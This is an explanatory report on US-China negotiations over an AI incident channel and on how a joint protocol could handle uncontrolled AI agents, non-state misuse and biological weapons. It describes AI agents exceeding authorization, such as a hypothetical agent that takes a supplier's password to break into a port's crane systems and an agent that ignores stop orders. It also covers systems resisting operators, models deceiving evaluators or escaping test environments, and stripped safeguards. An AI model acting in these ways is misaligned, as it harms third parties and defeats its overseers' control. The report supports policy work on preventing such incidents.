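# Joint government protocols on uncontrolled AI agents, non-state actors and biological weapons

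## The three risks and the parts of a joint protocol

A joint protocol is an agreed procedure, which may or may not be legally binding, by which two or more governments define, detect, report and discuss a danger. Governments have used such procedures for decades to warn each other about missile launches, naval encounters and outbreaks of disease. In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss one for artificial intelligence (AI), and at a summit in September their leaders agreed to set up a channel for "AI incidents". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists out-of-control AI agents, the hacking of infrastructure and the use of AI to help build biological weapons among the dangers that worry both sides.

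The two governments are rivals in AI, and neither trusts much of what the other says. A protocol between them has to settle which dangers both regard as shared and when one must notify the other. A government that reports an accident admits a weakness and may reveal what its companies' systems can do, and the government that receives the report has to judge whether it is true.

### Three risks

Arms control has dealt mostly with states that threaten other states. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, points out that AI adds threats from non-state groups and from systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. The risks differ mainly in who, if anyone, intends harm.

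An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by itself over many steps, such as running code, sending messages and logging in to websites. An uncontrolled AI agent is one that takes actions on computers or networks that its operator did not authorize or cannot promptly stop. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server without its operator's authorization is uncontrolled even if the operator shuts it down a minute later. A trading agent that had every permission it needed is also uncontrolled if it keeps selling after its operator has told it to stop.

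Researchers more often speak of "loss of control", which is a harder term to use in an agreement. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of researchers under Yoshua Bengio, reserves it for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails has technically escaped control. It also describes a scale from Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. "Deviation" causes harm without national consequences, "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control does maximal and permanent damage. The OpenAI agents that hacked into outside websites in 2026 seem to be a case of deviation. A protocol that covered only strict loss of control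 would be worthless, because any warning would come too late to prevent the damage.

All of this can happen without anyone intending it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system itself works to undermine human control. In an accident, many agents might compete for electricity or cash faster than people can intervene, and the remedy is something like a circuit breaker. For a system that resists its operators, the paper calls for an escalating response. A foreign government affected by either kind of incident would have the more basic concern of whether someone ordered it.

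Suppose an American software company has an AI agent look for weak points in the company's own servers. The agent finds a supplier's password, uses it to leave the company's network, and soon gets into the computers that schedule the cranes at a Chinese port, though nobody at the company told it to go there.

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist group, a criminal network or an individual. With this risk, someone intends the harm, but no government does. AI can give such people abilities that once required an army or a large organization. Chan calls this "malicious uplift" in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay for the Brookings Institution. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do harm beyond what other available tools already allow, so a chatbot that recites a library book provides none.

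Non-state actors are harder to separate from states than the definition suggests. Governments sometimes hire criminals or tolerate them. Qi Haotian, who responds to Chan from the Chinese side of the same unofficial dialogue, notes that companies, platforms and individual developers often sit between the state that regulates them and the people who use their tools.

For example, a gang might use an open-weight model to extort money from hospitals in Ohio and Sichuan. The maker of such a model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it and the maker cannot recall it. The gang could strip out the safeguards and route its attack on the American hospitals through Chinese servers to mislead investigators.

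A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that somebody prepares or spreads to cause disease or death. Either a state or a non-state actor may use one. Chan finds this especially worrying among the misuses he lists because an AI system without guardrails could guide a novice through work that used to require an expert. How much today's models add to that risk has to be tested. The user's identity matters a great deal for a protocol, because Washington and Beijing would both gain from stopping a terrorist with a pathogen, but neither would report its own weapons program. Both might report a case in which a laboratory technician with a grudge asks a chatbot, over several weeks, for help with a dangerous virus and orders supplies from a firm abroad. In this case, staff at the AI company notice the conversations, but staff at the supplier notice nothing.

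One event can involve all three risks. For example, an extremist group rents servers in a third country, runs an altered open-weight model there as an agent, and sets it to acquire the ingredients of a toxin. The police arrest the group, but nobody can switch off the agent, and it keeps breaking into suppliers' ordering systems in China and the United States. Officials in either capital who saw only the break-ins could not tell which of the three risks they faced.

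### Six parts of a protocol

A protocol can have up to six parts: a list of dangers, definitions, notification thresholds, contact points, consultation after an event, and verification. Each part applies to the case of the agent in the port's computers.

A protocol's list of dangers determines which events it covers. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes including malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended cross-border effects, while sending clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) proposes a modest agenda of cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. It excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

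The port case fits both lists if it was an accident, but officials in Beijing cannot know that in the first hours. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings points out that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. A list that excludes state attacks therefore has to include doubtful cases, because those are the events the two sides most need to talk about.

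A joint protocol also needs definitions, and governments have not agreed on what an AI incident is. A broad definition covers any event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or unauthorized access. The agent meets that definition as soon as it is inside the port's network. Elmgren and Koh prefer to limit the term to discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Under their definition, the agent's actions might not count as an incident until it interfered with the cranes. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the US-China channel for the news agency AFP, asked in The Straits Times whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals appeared together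 with Sisson's, wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

A notification threshold is the stated condition that, once met, obliges a party to inform the other. In a voluntary protocol the obligation is only political. The threshold might be, for example, that an agent has entered a computer system in the other country without permission and its operator has failed to stop it within two hours. An American company that spots strange traffic at ten in the evening and still cannot stop the agent at midnight would have met this threshold. A lower threshold would swamp the two governments with trivial alerts, each of which would tell a rival a little about what American agents can do. With a higher one, the warning would arrive after Chinese engineers had found the intruder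 and drawn their own conclusions. A more basic problem is that Washington can pass on only what the company has told it, and Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic systems for reporting incidents remain underdeveloped in both countries.

The contact point is the named office that sends and receives notifications for a government. At a quarter past midnight, the American duty officer writes to the Chinese one that an agent run by a private company has entered the port's network, and that no one ordered it to go there. The officer lists the addresses the agent uses and explains how to block it. That message has to reach someone who understands it and can wake someone with authority. Elmgren and Koh doubt that the existing US-China hotlines would be adequate, partly because they lack specialists who could describe such an event and judge how serious it is.

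The two sides consult after the agent is shut off. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren list review after an incident as one of four functions of a standing dialogue, along with shared definitions, routine exchange of information and notification procedures. In the port case, engineers from both sides might compare logs a few weeks later. The Americans would explain how the agent got access to the supplier's password, the Chinese might complain that two hours was too long, and the two sides could change the threshold.

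Godek and Elmgren's four functions do not include verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Chinese officials would want to know whether the alert was true and whether it came on time. The port's logs would show when the agent got in, from which addresses, and what it touched. They would not contain the company's instructions to the agent, so unless the company opened its records, Chinese officials would have to take America's word that no one ordered the break-in. An incident that Washington never reported would be even harder to establish.

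States can verify an agreement through inspections and exchanges of data. They can also use national technical means, such as their own satellites and signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals), to monitor another state without its consent. These methods suit objects that are large and hard to hide. Sullivan contrasts missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, with algorithms, which are hard to count and whose capabilities are even harder to discern. Michael O'Hanlon, in a reply to Chan, makes a similar point about biological laboratories, which, like computers, lack a large and distinctive physical footprint. A satellite can photograph a data center but cannot show whether an agent inside it has escaped its operator's control. Signals intelligence might intercept alarmed phone calls about the escape, but a government that quoted them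 would reveal its source.

### Promises to warn and promises to hold back

The usual names for agreements between states mix up how firmly the states bind themselves with what they promise. A state that breaks a binding treaty violates international law. A political commitment creates no legal duty and rests on the reputation of the people who made it. It can also be unwritten. After the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

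A limit on capabilities caps or bans what states build, own or use. Two states might agree on a maximum number of warheads or, in principle, on a ceiling on the computing power used to train one AI model. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its capabilities. Advance notice of a military exercise is a standard example. A hotline, a direct line for urgent messages, is a narrow confidence-building measure. It supplies only one of a protocol's six parts, the contact points, and does not oblige either state to answer.

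How binding an agreement is does not depend on what it promises. A treaty may require its parties only to warn each other, and leaders may promise restraint in a non-binding communiqué. War on the Rocks (2026) treats the US-China channel as a confidence-building measure because it does not restrain either country's AI and has no verification or enforcement.

Rivals can agree on a channel of this kind more easily than on limits because a broken promise does less damage. If two states cap the power of their AI systems and one cheats, the honest one falls behind in a technology that both regard as decisive, so neither will want to sign without a reliable way to check the other. If they promise to warn each other and one keeps silent, the honest one has revealed some facts about an accident but keeps all its AI systems, so it can accept weak verification. War on the Rocks adds that great powers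 unsure of what AI will do for their armed forces are likely to resist any constraint on developing it, and Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A government may want something in return even for a promise to warn. Elmgren and Koh note that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms. They think the strongest safeguard is that both governments fear the danger about equally, so neither can use the channel as leverage.

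A promise to warn does not prevent the danger from arising. In the example, the American company broke no rule of the protocol when it deployed its agent with so little supervision, and the gang's altered model would stay in circulation however quickly the two governments shared information about it. Chan proposes that the two countries share information about malicious users and open an emergency line, both of which are promises to warn. He also proposes common safety guidelines for AI models, including guardrails against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, because malicious users can otherwise turn to whichever country's systems are least restrictive. Such guidelines would be a restraint, though on companies rather than armies. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese respondent, doubts that two countries are enough, since AI spreads too widely for a bilateral deal to keep malicious users from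 the laxest systems.

A government that orders an attack with AI won't report it either, but its rival may still learn something from the silence. War on the Rocks suggests that confidence-building creates expectations, and that departures from them could provide early warning. Elmgren and Koh's advice to keep the channel in routine use between emergencies would help, because silence is noticeable only when the two sides normally exchange messages regularly.

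## The US-China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders first agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met south of San Francisco on 15 November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Three years later, the two governments do not appear to have published any rules for their planned AI incident channel. For more than two of those years, they held no formal talks on AI risks.

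### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and the State Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, led the American side, according to 世界新聞網's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

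Afterwards the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the meeting produced no joint statement, common project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A year later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) still presented the results as modest.

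Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, blames Beijing for the stalled meeting. In remarks quoted in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), he recalls that American technical experts wanted to discuss safety while their Chinese counterparts focused on export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He concluded that China's first priority was to catch up in AI and that it would not negotiate in good faith about shared risks. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude from the meeting that each delegation should pair senior officials with real technical experts.

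McGuire gives one side's account, and Chinese officials may have been interested in safety even though they complained about chips. If he is right, though, chips were already displacing discussion of the shared dangers at the first meeting.

Biden and Xi got further on a narrower subject when they agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to a Reuters report in Jagran's *AI ने बढ़ाई दुनिया की टेंशन* (2024). The nuclear agreement was a promise of restraint, but an easy one to make, because neither government is likely to want a machine to have that power. It also left both governments free to use AI in earlier steps, such as detecting an incoming missile or drawing up a president's options.

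Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would build on the Lima agreement by working out detailed rules for assessing risk and bringing in other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France. His views appear in aisafetychina's survey of Chinese opinion in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

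The Geneva delegations never met for a second round. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and escalated a trade war with China that year. When he met Xi in Busan later in 2025, the two named AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, according to 世界新聞網. But formal talks on AI risks did not resume until 2026.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing for a summit from 13 to 15 May 2026. In April the American company Anthropic had announced that it would not release its Mythos Preview model to the public because it was too good at hacking. The model had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and could combine several into an attack without an expert's help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models would reach a similar level in six to twelve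 months. Both governments had reason to worry about who else might obtain such a model. Tech Times treats Mythos as the immediate reason that AI safety reached the summit's agenda.

Treasury Secretary Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, alongside those on trade and investment. According to aisafetychina, he described the purpose of the AI talks as stopping the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. In an interview reported by 世界新聞網, he said the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors.

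A protocol like this would mainly affect how companies guard and release their models, and it need not require either government to report anything. It could also be awkward for China, which promotes open-weight models abroad. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned at the time of the summit that security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She wanted the two countries to share reports of safety incidents and methods for testing models, but said China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone.

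Beijing's announcement was much vaguer. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors. Both countries nonetheless seem to have feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

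Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but that period had passed by mid-July. On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two sides were planning to meet in September, before a visit by Xi to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of that visit. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks on it in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His May proposal had been about keeping models away from third parties. The September proposal would also cover an accident at an American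 or Chinese company.

Diplomats and security officials had led the delegations in Geneva, but the negotiators in New York were two economic officials who also handled the trade dispute. This may have helped keep AI on the agenda, because the trade talks gave the two men regular reasons to meet. The overlap also made it easier for either side to ask for something unrelated in return for a concession on AI.

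### What the two governments published in September

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and both governments published their accounts two days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the AI passages of the White House fact sheet. The Straits Times quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's text, part of an eight-point list of what the leaders agreed. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a separate ministry statement on the name of the technology. The table compares these passages.

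| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
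| Misuse by non-state actors | Nothing | Nothing |
| Human control | Nothing | Nothing |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two texts describe the channel and the dialogue in almost the same words, which suggests that officials negotiated those sentences together. The only open difference is over the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House claimed that Xi had accepted "super intelligence" as a replacement. The Chinese ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and its text still uses "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one meeting can produce two accounts of what a leader accepted. The same could happen with a more important word, such as "incident".

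Human control came up only in spoken remarks. Xi told Trump at the White House that their countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*. In a post earlier that day, Trump had written that super intelligence should stay "exactly where it is", and that this was also what China wanted. Xi did not seem to endorse that position in his remarks.

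Neither text specifies which incidents justify using the channel, what information the two sides would share or when the channel would open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out these omissions in the White House announcement. The governments had agreed to create contact points and to consult, but had not settled a protocol's definitions or notification threshold. Outside experts have proposed designs to fill these gaps.

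The leaders also agreed to work on communication between their armed forces. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing and communicating during military crises, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI agent broke into a military network, officials might then have two channels, and the published passages do not explain what each would handle.

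At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. The reporter said China had long favored a broad multilateral approach that included ethical rules and human control, while Washington wanted something limited to AI safety and warnings between particular parties. Guo did not dispute the comparison. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to 經濟通's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*.

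### Who put the three dangers on the agenda

Bessent publicly named the spread of powerful models to non-state actors as a subject for the talks in May. AFP reported a longer list that included out-of-control agents and biological weapons, but did not attribute it to an official.

Chinese experts came closer to naming all three risks. Sun suggested that the governments assess loss of control over AI agents and misuse by terrorists. His Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian wrote about non-state actors gaining new means of cyber and biological attack, and about AI malfunctions that a rival could mistake for a deliberate attack. Both published their proposals shortly before or during Trump's visit in May, and aisafetychina cautions that such views help shape the Chinese debate but are not government policy. Amodei, speaking for a company rather than a government, told the UN Security Council in September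 that countries could start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Neither government appears to have published a text in which the two jointly identify major risks. The September passages mention only "risks and benefits". Officials may have discussed a list in private, but the published record does not show that Washington and Beijing have agreed to treat all three dangers as shared.

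### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent previewed the next summit in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York. He said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel through which the two countries would warn each other of serious incidents, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He said the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

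The exchange of testing practices was new to the public agenda. To share these practices, each side would have to reveal something about which dangerous skills it tests models for, but not necessarily its results. If both sides tested for the same skills, they might also find it easier to agree on when a model is dangerous enough to warrant a warning.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent and He Lifeng attended. The table compares American statements from before and after the meeting with the Chinese account from Xinhua, as relayed in 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

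| | American statements | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Bessent, 10 November: a direct channel for serious incidents | Nothing |
| Dialogue | Bessent, 10 November: exchange of practices for testing models before release | Xi: more communication and coordination on AI |
| Misuse | Bessent, 20 November: "dangerous" Chinese models already serve in cyberattacks | Xi: prevent AI security risks, with no examples |
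| Human control | Bessent, 20 November: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of armed forces |
| Next steps | Trump, after the meeting: joint work on reasonable rules | An action plan for "constructive strategic stability" in the whole relationship |

The September texts described the same agreement in nearly the same words, but these statements hardly overlap. Human control is the only point that both sides mention. Xi's principle covers every use of AI without requiring anything specific, while Bessent's would rule out a specific kind of conduct, but only in military operations.

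Bessent announced the military understanding only in a CNBC television interview after returning from China, and his wording left its scope unclear. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. A drone that chooses and attacks a single truck on its own would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Because there is no written text, each government can adopt the version that suits it.

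Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as translated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It did not describe the understanding in Bessent's terms. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but so far Bessent is the only public source for it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

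Progress on the September agreement is harder to see. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the meeting that the details of the incident channel would be settled within days. Neither Reuters' account of Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account in 聯合新聞網 mentions the channel or model testing. The two sides may have discussed both in private, but they had promised an exchange by November and have disclosed little about what came of it.

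### What "guardrails" meant

Trump has used the word "guardrails" for most of what he might do with Xi on AI. On the flight home from Beijing in May, he said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked which ones, he replied, "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Before the September summit he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the US Department of Justice, which enforces American law and has no part in a joint arrangement with China.

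After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some limits on super intelligence were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He went a little further on Fox News, saying both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. Trump did not describe a particular rule in either interview, so reports that the leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" show only that both are willing to have some.

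Around the same time, Trump said in a speech at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not permit rules that stifled it. He had told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and after Xi's visit he said the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These statements are compatible with a deal with Xi if Trump objects mainly to rules made or enforced by an international body. A channel between two governments would require much less of him, since the United States would decide what to report. A shared safety standard for American companies might be harder for him to accept, whoever wrote it.

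### Why each side talks, and what holds it back

Bessent told CNBC in May that the United States could hold these talks "because we are in the lead". Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve them. This motive may not last if China catches up. Washington also has a practical interest in keeping stolen or copied models away from criminals. But Bessent still sees the lead as the best defense, and said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because Chinese models were already being used for cyberattacks. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the United States sees China as a partner against misuse or a source of it.

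Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophe from AI as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Bessent is therefore negotiating about dangers that Trump has at times refused to take seriously.

Chinese leaders gain standing from the talks. Xi describes China and the United States as the two leading AI nations, with a shared responsibility. In July, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing can present itself as responsible both to Washington and to poorer countries that fear being excluded from the technology. It also wants concessions, and Roytburg counts looser chip controls among Xi's top requests for the September summit.

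Chinese state media and commentators doubted that the United States wanted the talks for the sake of safety. They argued that the Trump administration had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). A call to slow down can easily arouse the same suspicion, because if everyone slowed down at the same moment, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. The day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose companies both favor coordinating the pace of frontier AI development, appeared before the UN Security Council. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organization, warned the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

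Events in November supported the skeptics. On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power from chips they cannot buy. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under license, and that Chinese firms had ordered few because China was trying to build up its own chip industry.

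The United States had also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked on 16 November whether the agreement would affect the summit, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles. But she confirmed that the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

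The summit went ahead, which suggests that Beijing does not make talks on AI conditional on chips. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding. Chip controls could still harm working-level exchanges, because Chinese engineers will share as little as they can if they expect every detail about a model to help American officials decide what to restrict next. This would affect the incident channel first, since every warning reveals something about a model.

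Trump and Xi agreed in September to meet again at the Group of 20 summit, which Trump will host at his golf club in Miami. The NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) places that meeting in December. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January, so Bessent and He Lifeng may have to negotiate over tariffs and the AI channel in the same few weeks.

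## What a US-China protocol on AI incidents could contain

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Researchers in both countries have published designs that answer some of these questions. The designs differ mainly on how serious an event must be before one government warns the other, and on whether the governments should ask each other for more than warnings.

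### A standing dialogue and an emergency channel

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has produced two linked designs. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, whose four functions range from agreeing on definitions to reviewing incidents. Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, and subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both the civilian and military sides. The format is based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The two governments would introduce the dialogue in phases. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier US-China dialogues that such talks survive if the meetings are regular, the agenda is narrow and both sides benefit.

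Subgroups make sense because the four functions need different people. Engineers can spend months on a definition, while notifications need a duty officer available at any hour.

Work on definitions could start from Chinese documents. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers loss of control and misuse in biology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. The risks listed in version 3.0, which is guidance rather than law, include models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

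American officials may have less they can share. Under an executive order of June 2026, national security agencies test models' hacking skills to decide which ones need special review. The benchmark is secret because publishing the threshold could reveal the agencies' own hacking abilities. The two governments could probably compare the terms they use long before they could share thresholds.

Elmgren and Koh, also at IAPS, focus on notification. They want a dedicated channel for urgent incidents with three tiers of use, drawing on the distinctions between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Officials would exchange technical facts but would not assign blame or trade intelligence. Existing lines are too slow for this. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call,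 so the agent in the port would have had two days in the crane computers before the two sides spoke.

Civilian agencies would run this channel, because political quarrels seem to disrupt military contacts most easily. In one version, the State Department leads, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. Their counterparts would be China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Godek and Elmgren would include military specialists and adapt the existing defense lines for military AI in the physical world. The two designs are compatible if officers use the defense lines to discuss incidents such as a drone straying too close to a warship, and civilians handle incidents such as a company's uncontrolled AI agent.

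Finding the right people may be hard, because officials who understand frontier models rarely have authority over them. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but only because the companies agree to it, and in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days. China's foreign ministry represents the country abroad but lacks the rank to direct the internet regulator or the army. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the same gap and proposes starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could grow into something more formal. That order seems right because a contact point needs little more than a named official, a telephone and an interpreter.

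Each government also needs to learn of incidents before its contact point can report them. No federal law requires American AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and the White House's recent accord with AI companies sets no deadline for reporting them. In China, several agencies share oversight, and some lack the skill to assess an advanced model. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh would set up the channel before domestic reporting systems are complete, because those may take too long to build.

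Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with the help of an AI model called Astra, is more ambitious. Bessent and He Lifeng would meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, to discuss subjects ranging from nuclear command to job losses. The two men could provide the authority that a technical office lacks, but such a broad agenda conflicts with Godek and Elmgren's finding about which dialogues last.

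### Proposals on non-state actors

The Brookings-Tsinghua essays on non-state actors propose more than warnings. Chan's common safety guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", his term for malicious users switching to whichever country's models are laxer. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, give some support for this concern, citing an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. However, the guidelines would do little about open-weight models that have already been released.

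Chan also proposes that the governments share information about people who try to misuse AI. This could include what they attempted, sample prompts and outputs, how they typically behave, and who they might be. Agencies and companies in the other country could then recognize the same person or method. The two countries have cooperated in this way before, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

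One use of the emergency line in Chan's plan is to correct mistakes about who is behind an attack. In the earlier example, where a gang attacks hospitals in Ohio through Chinese servers, Chinese officials could use the line to deny involvement and, more usefully, to offer the server records.

Qi Haotian broadly agrees with Chan but sets three conditions. Cooperation should deal with specific dangerous uses and leave political values aside. It should advance in small steps. For example, each country could separately adopt guardrails on chemical and biological outputs while experts from both work through scenarios together. It should also leave room for economic development, especially in poorer countries. This last condition is likely to cause the most trouble, because Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals conflicts with China's promotion of open-weight models.

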